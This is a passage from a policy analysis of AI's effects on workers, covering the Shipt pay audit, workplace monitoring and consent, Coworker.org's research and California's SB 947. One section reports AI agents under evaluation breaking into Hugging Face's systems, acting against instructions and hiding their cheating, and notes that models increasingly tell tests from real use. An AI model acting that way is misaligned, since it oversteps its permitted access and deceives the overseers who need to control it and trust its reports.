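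The Shipt audit gives this side its best kind of evidence because the losses had already happened and the researchers could state them in cents per order. They fell on people with low pay, no union and no legal right to bargain. The remedy is also easy, since Shipt had published its formula for years and could do so again. Seeing the problem doesn't require accepting a forecast about future technology, and the shoppers whose pay fell lose more money with each month of delay.

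### The case for severity

Shipt could undo a pay cut by restoring the old rule and paying workers the difference. If people lose control of a very capable AI system, they may never get a chance to fix the mistake. This is the center of the case for long-term safety, and it holds even if the chance of losing control is small. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive carries the same number of expected deaths as a disaster that is certain to kill about 80 million people.

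The usual objection is that the 1 percent is a guess. Nobody can audit it as the MIT researchers audited V2, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI said in a July report that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has gone.

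The evidence has also changed quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, although they were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system.

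This doesn't mean February's assessment was wrong, because the Safety Report described a loss of control with no clear way back, and people did stop the Hugging Face attack. The UN panel uses a lower bar, under which control is lost once humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and it does not predict a severe case. But after a real break-in, the concern is not purely speculative. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the agents had acted against instructions and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

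Some of the warnings come from people who build these systems. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that leading figures in the field had backed a warning of possible human extinction from a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. One of them, Paul Christiano, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," and was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. Expert alarm is weaker evidence than a measurement, but "long-term" no longer fits a danger that some insiders think could come so soon.

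Lab employees who raise these fears may need protection from their employers, and this is where Coworker.org's experience is most relevant to AI safety. They could use the kind of coaching it has given Google employees. They may need it more than baristas do, because US labor law protects joint action over pay and working conditions much more clearly than protests about a product's danger to the public.

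### How the two compare

The two sides also share some concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced a statement against building superintelligence, lists economic displacement and disempowerment first among its concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts effects on the labor market among its systemic risks, though its summary is about automation and reports early signs of falling demand for junior workers in fields such as writing. A discussion of AI and work that covers only lost jobs will miss the effect of V2, which changed what the job paid without taking anyone's job.

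An average pay cut of 11 percent for two in five of a few hundred volunteers is a real injury, but it is far less severe than the possible death of most people, even if we heavily discount that risk for uncertainty. Someone with a grant to spend only on the worst outcomes from AI should not spend it on pay formulas.

That is a poor reason to leave pay formulas alone. The two problems have different causes and mostly need different people to fix them. Publishing a pay formula would not help contain a rogue agent, and shoppers could still have their pay cut by a perfectly obedient AI. The two causes compete for foundation money and legislators' time, but state labor enforcers, who have no part in controlling frontier AI, are responsible for much of the work on pay. Minnesota's attorney general, for example, could sue Shipt without taking researchers away from AI safety.

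## Workplace monitoring, worker consent and who sets the rules

### Knowing and refusing

Coworker.org's research gives two reasons to discount workers' agreement to being monitored by their employer. Workers often don't know what the software collects, and they can't easily refuse when they might lose money or their job for doing so. Sam Adler-Bell and Michelle Miller, Coworker.org's co-founder, made both points in *The Datafication of Employment*, a 2018 report for The Century Foundation, a think tank.

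Adler-Bell and Miller wrote that most workers have "scarcely an inkling" that employers profit from their data. US employers had to tell job applicants about a credit check, for example, but not about other personal data they got from brokers. Their best example of how hard it can be to refuse is the workplace wellness program. Staff who join may hand over fitness-tracker readings and health assessments, and outside firms can mine employee data for details such as which prescription drugs people take. Joining is usually optional, but employers may reward it with cheaper health insurance. Adler-Bell and Miller write that data firms extract this information from workers "as a condition of their employment," which is too strong for a program that people can decline. Losing the discount is more like a charge for refusing, and it is hardest on workers with the least money.

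A Walmart phone app raises both problems. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker.org and Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society described it in Stanford Social Innovation Review, drawing on Data & Society's research. Walmart asked employees to install the app on their own phones to check inventory. The app required constant access to the phone's camera and location, and it kept sharing information with Walmart after a shift unless the worker remembered to turn it off. Workers who agreed to use the app to check inventory might not have realized they were also agreeing to share this information. Negrón and Nguyen don't report how many people installed the app or what happened to anyone who refused.

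Better information solves only the first problem. A worker who understands exactly what the app does and dislikes it still has to decide whether refusing is worth the risk.

People accept nearly everything about a job under some pressure, including the pay and the hours, so monitoring isn't unusual in that respect. But the US minimum wage applies even to someone who understands the offer and would happily work for less. If monitoring is like pay, that supports setting minimum standards for monitoring too.

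Consent still has some value. Adler-Bell and Miller themselves say that many workers would appreciate a productivity tracker, and that problems start when workers have no input and no way to contest the results. An engineer with three other job offers can turn down a tracker far more easily than a warehouse worker with none. Consent means most when workers can decline a tool without losing anything.

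Even then, a worker's choice may not protect them. *SB 947* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a product that uses staff surveys and personnel data to flag groups or locations likely to unionize. A worker who skips the survey can still work at a flagged location.

### What could replace individual consent

Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) covers alternatives including data rights, bans on collection and union bargaining. The Walmart app is a convenient example for comparing the main options.

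The mildest option is notice, which would require Walmart to tell workers, before they installed the app, that it used the camera and tracked their location. Giving notice is easy for the employer and leaves it free to do what it likes afterwards. Keeping up with such notices also takes a lot of time. Adler-Bell and Miller cite a 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 250 working hours.

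Limiting what employers can use the data for goes further. Walmart could use location data to help someone find stock, for example, but not to discipline them for a long lunch. Such a rule keeps the useful part of the tool, but workers would struggle to tell when a manager had broken it. A ban is easier to police. If the law forbade tracking after a shift, workers wouldn't have to risk refusing it. But a broad ban would also block uses that workers might want.

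Collective bargaining lets workers refuse together, so no one takes the risk alone, and lets them trade one concession for another. As examples, Negrón and Nguyen cite the Teamsters, who have fought automated firings of delivery workers based solely on monitoring data, and the hospitality union UNITE HERE, which has won data privacy protections in bargaining. But most American workers don't have a union.

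Adler-Bell and Miller also proposed that workers own the data they generate and negotiate over its value. But by their own argument, workers can't refuse to hand over data, so they can't hold out for a good price either unless a union negotiates for them.

### The Little Tech catalog

Coworker.org's largest piece of evidence about workplace technology is a database of more than 550 products involved in hiring, monitoring, pay, benefits or training. In *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers*, Negrón (2021) explained how her team compiled it between November 2020 and May 2021. The idea came partly from conversations with workers who had used the petition site during the pandemic and kept encountering new technology, from temperature scanners to payday-loan apps. Where possible, the team recorded each product's target industries, data policies, investors and upcoming patents. They left out non-US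 products and big gig companies such as Uber, and acknowledged missing hundreds of other products. They stopped collecting once they felt they had enough evidence that Little Tech was pervasive.

That is a reasonable way to show that a market exists, but not how big it is, because the team used its judgment about when to stop and the list isn't a sample. Negrón also reports that 31 percent of the products emerged in 2020 or 2021, but the team was looking for recent products, so this share doesn't necessarily indicate a boom.

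Most of what the team recorded comes from what vendors publish about themselves. Vendors have good reason to exaggerate what their software can do, and a feature advertised on a website may have few buyers. The catalog is therefore much better evidence of what is on sale than of how many employers use it or whom it hurts. The same weakness affects Negrón's finding that most of the products lack the safeguards to prevent discrimination, because a company that publishes no bias test results may have kept them private or may never have tested.

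Negrón saw part of this problem and argued that regulators could learn from workers' complaints about the "off-label" uses of a product, meaning whatever employers do with it beyond its stated purpose. Her case study of GoPuff, a delivery startup, shows how much those complaints can add. Solink, a camera company, said on its site that GoPuff used its system to identify theft and "unproductive activities," which is good evidence that GoPuff used the cameras. The evidence of harm is weaker and comes largely from Reddit, where workers complained, for example, that managers could see the tips on each order and give the best-tipped orders to their favorites. If they were right, the software only made an old kind of favoritism easier.

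The catalog is most persuasive on a narrower point about regulation. Negrón warned that proposed laws covering only companies above a certain size, such as $50 million in annual revenue, could miss smaller ones that hold a lot of data. Her example was Argyle, a data broker with estimated revenue under $30 million that, by her account, already held the employment records of 80 percent of gig workers. If that figure is even roughly right, a $50 million revenue threshold alone would miss a company that holds most gig workers' records, but a low enough threshold for the number of people in a company's records would cover it.

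A second report, *Little Tech Goes Global* (Negrón and colleagues, 2025), examines six selected countries: Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. It adds more about how the technology is actually used. Sanitation workers who wore "wellness" devices were fined for resting, and companies in Mexico and Colombia visited workers' homes and collected data on their families. Brazil, Mexico and India have privacy laws, but the researchers found weak enforcement, and many vendors posted copied privacy notices while keeping worker data indefinitely. This is a reason not to rely on notice alone. The examples can't show how common such practices are in any of the six countries.

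Testing the software directly avoids having to trust vendors. In 2026 a university-led team tested nine monitoring platforms and found that all nine sent worker data to outside companies. Nine products can't represent a market of hundreds, and a transfer doesn't prove misuse, since one company may pay another to store its files. But the test shows what the software does, which Coworker.org's much longer list mostly can't. The transfers also make consent look even weaker, because a worker who agrees to let an employer see some data hasn't obviously agreed to share it with companies they have never heard of.

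### Experts in a worker-led program

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments on automated surveillance and management of workers. In her *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information* (2023), Negrón asked the office on Coworker.org's behalf to convene vendors, together with labor regulators, to learn what their products do. She also asked for more research on how the tools, especially those that score workers as risks, affect groups that discrimination law protects. She asked the office to promote algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of a system's likely effects, and to issue guidance requiring vendors and employers to get third-party evaluations.

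These are largely expert tools. In worker-led governance, workers choose the questions, hold the evidence and have a binding say in the decision. In the comment, Negrón drew on conversations with workers and faulted one health-monitoring vendor for not making clear how it included home health aides in its design. But none of the comment's main requests would let monitored workers choose an evaluator, read the evaluation or block a purchase.

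There are decent reasons for that. A White House science office couldn't give workers bargaining rights, so it made sense to ask it for things it could do. Workers also can't inspect most of this software by themselves. Negrón admits in her comment that she couldn't tell which employers used several of the products she described, or how some of the products made their predictions. The Shipt shoppers also needed a researcher to turn their screenshots into an audit.

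Experts may test only for what they know how to measure. Suppose a warehouse uses software that counts every trip to the bathroom against a worker. An auditor could find that it counts men's and women's trips with equal accuracy and pass it as unbiased. The workers might want to ask whether anyone should count the trips at all. An evaluator paid by the vendor has even less reason to raise that question.

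Coworker.org's comment goes no further than expert review, so it fits the worker-led ideal only as a first step. It would fit better if workers could help set the terms of an evaluation and see the result. Coworker.org's other writing suggests support for this, since Negrón's 2021 report calls for building "worker voice and worker power" alongside regulation.

### The employers' case

Employers have real reasons to monitor workers. Negrón gave the White House a list of intrusive products, some of which their makers describe as safety tools. VoxelAI's software checks security camera footage for hazards, and Modjoul's wearable devices warn workers about movements likely to injure them. Employers use other tools to identify employees who might leak data. Amazon screens warehouse staff for theft as they leave. Managers also argue that software assesses performance more objectively than a supervisor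 who has favorites.

But a tool bought for one of these reasons can easily serve another. GoPuff's cameras could catch a thief and also pick out a slow worker. Safety systems can also be wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a company whose cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost a bonus as a result. These problems are reasons to limit what an employer can do with the footage and to let drivers challenge the results, but not to ban cameras from vans.

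Business groups object more to the cost and breadth of regulation than to the idea of protecting workers. *Request for Veto* (2025), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other organizations, argued that a state bill, SB 7, would regulate even low-risk tools at employers of every size, impose "unprecedented compliance burdens" and set costly penalties for any misstep.

The complaint about breadth has some merit. SB 7 would have required a written notice for software that helped make almost any decision about a worker's schedule, tasks or training that had a material effect. The bill text in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) includes exceptions for tools such as spam filters and calculators, but a medium-sized employer could still have sent staff many notices. Workers who receive many notices tend not to read them, as happens with privacy policies. The complaint about penalties is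 weaker. The bill set a civil penalty of $500, although the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor could also have sued for punitive damages and legal fees.

### What California passed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025. According to National Law Review, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools." Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, then introduced a narrower version, SB 947. Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

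According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If they rely mainly on one, a human must corroborate the decision. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, overstated this when it reported that the new laws ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone. GovBuddy's summary says the law depends on the worker's consent, but the statute's text contains no such condition.

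| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new tool, naming whoever created it | None |
| Notice after discipline or firing | Yes, if the employer relied mainly on the tool | Yes, on the same condition |
| Access to the worker's own data | A copy of the latest 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Human review | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the output or drop it |
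| Independent contractors | Explicitly covered | Not mentioned |

SB 947 is tougher than SB 7 in one respect. A manager who can't corroborate the software's output must not use it. Once a worker shows that the employer used the software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't mainly rely on the software. But while a June draft required an independent investigation, the manager may now corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A manager could check a warehouse worker's low score by rereading the scanner log behind it, even if the scanner was faulty.

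The loss of advance notice matters for research like Coworker.org's. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers which vendor built each system, and the June draft of SB 947 would have given workers who asked for their data the product's name and any completed impact assessment. Workers could have pooled this information to learn which employers use which products, the main information missing from the Little Tech catalog. The final law requires none of these disclosures. It also drops SB 7's ban on using these systems to collect data for undisclosed purposes, so it would do little about an app like Walmart's, which gathers data even when no one is fired.

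SB 7 also barred employers from using software to "predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. SB 947 changes the "or" to "and," so the clause reads "predict and take adverse action." Under a literal reading, an employer could use software to forecast which workers will organize without violating that clause, as long as it didn't act against them. A court might read the clause more broadly.

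SB 947 wouldn't have helped the Shipt shoppers much either, because it regulates discipline and firing but not most pay decisions, and Shipt treats its shoppers as contractors.

Newsom signed other workplace bills the same day. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognize emotions, with some exceptions, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the practices targeted by an earlier draft invasive and "scientifically questionable," which makes a ban easier to defend, because employers lose little by giving up a tool that doesn't work. HR Dive noted that AB 1883 does not restrict most workplace surveillance and permits monitoring for safety. Another law, SB 951, deals with layoffs caused by AI.

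Unions led the campaign for these laws. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored all four, including SB 947, AB 1331 and AB 1883 jointly with the Teamsters. No evidence links Coworker.org to any of the four laws, though it had raised many of the same concerns in its research years earlier.

SB 947 also gives workers a binding say only through unions. A union and an employer can opt out of the law if their contract explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to win limits on data collection that the legislature didn't pass, but because the law doesn't define how much protection is enough, a weak union could give up the right to human review in exchange for very little.
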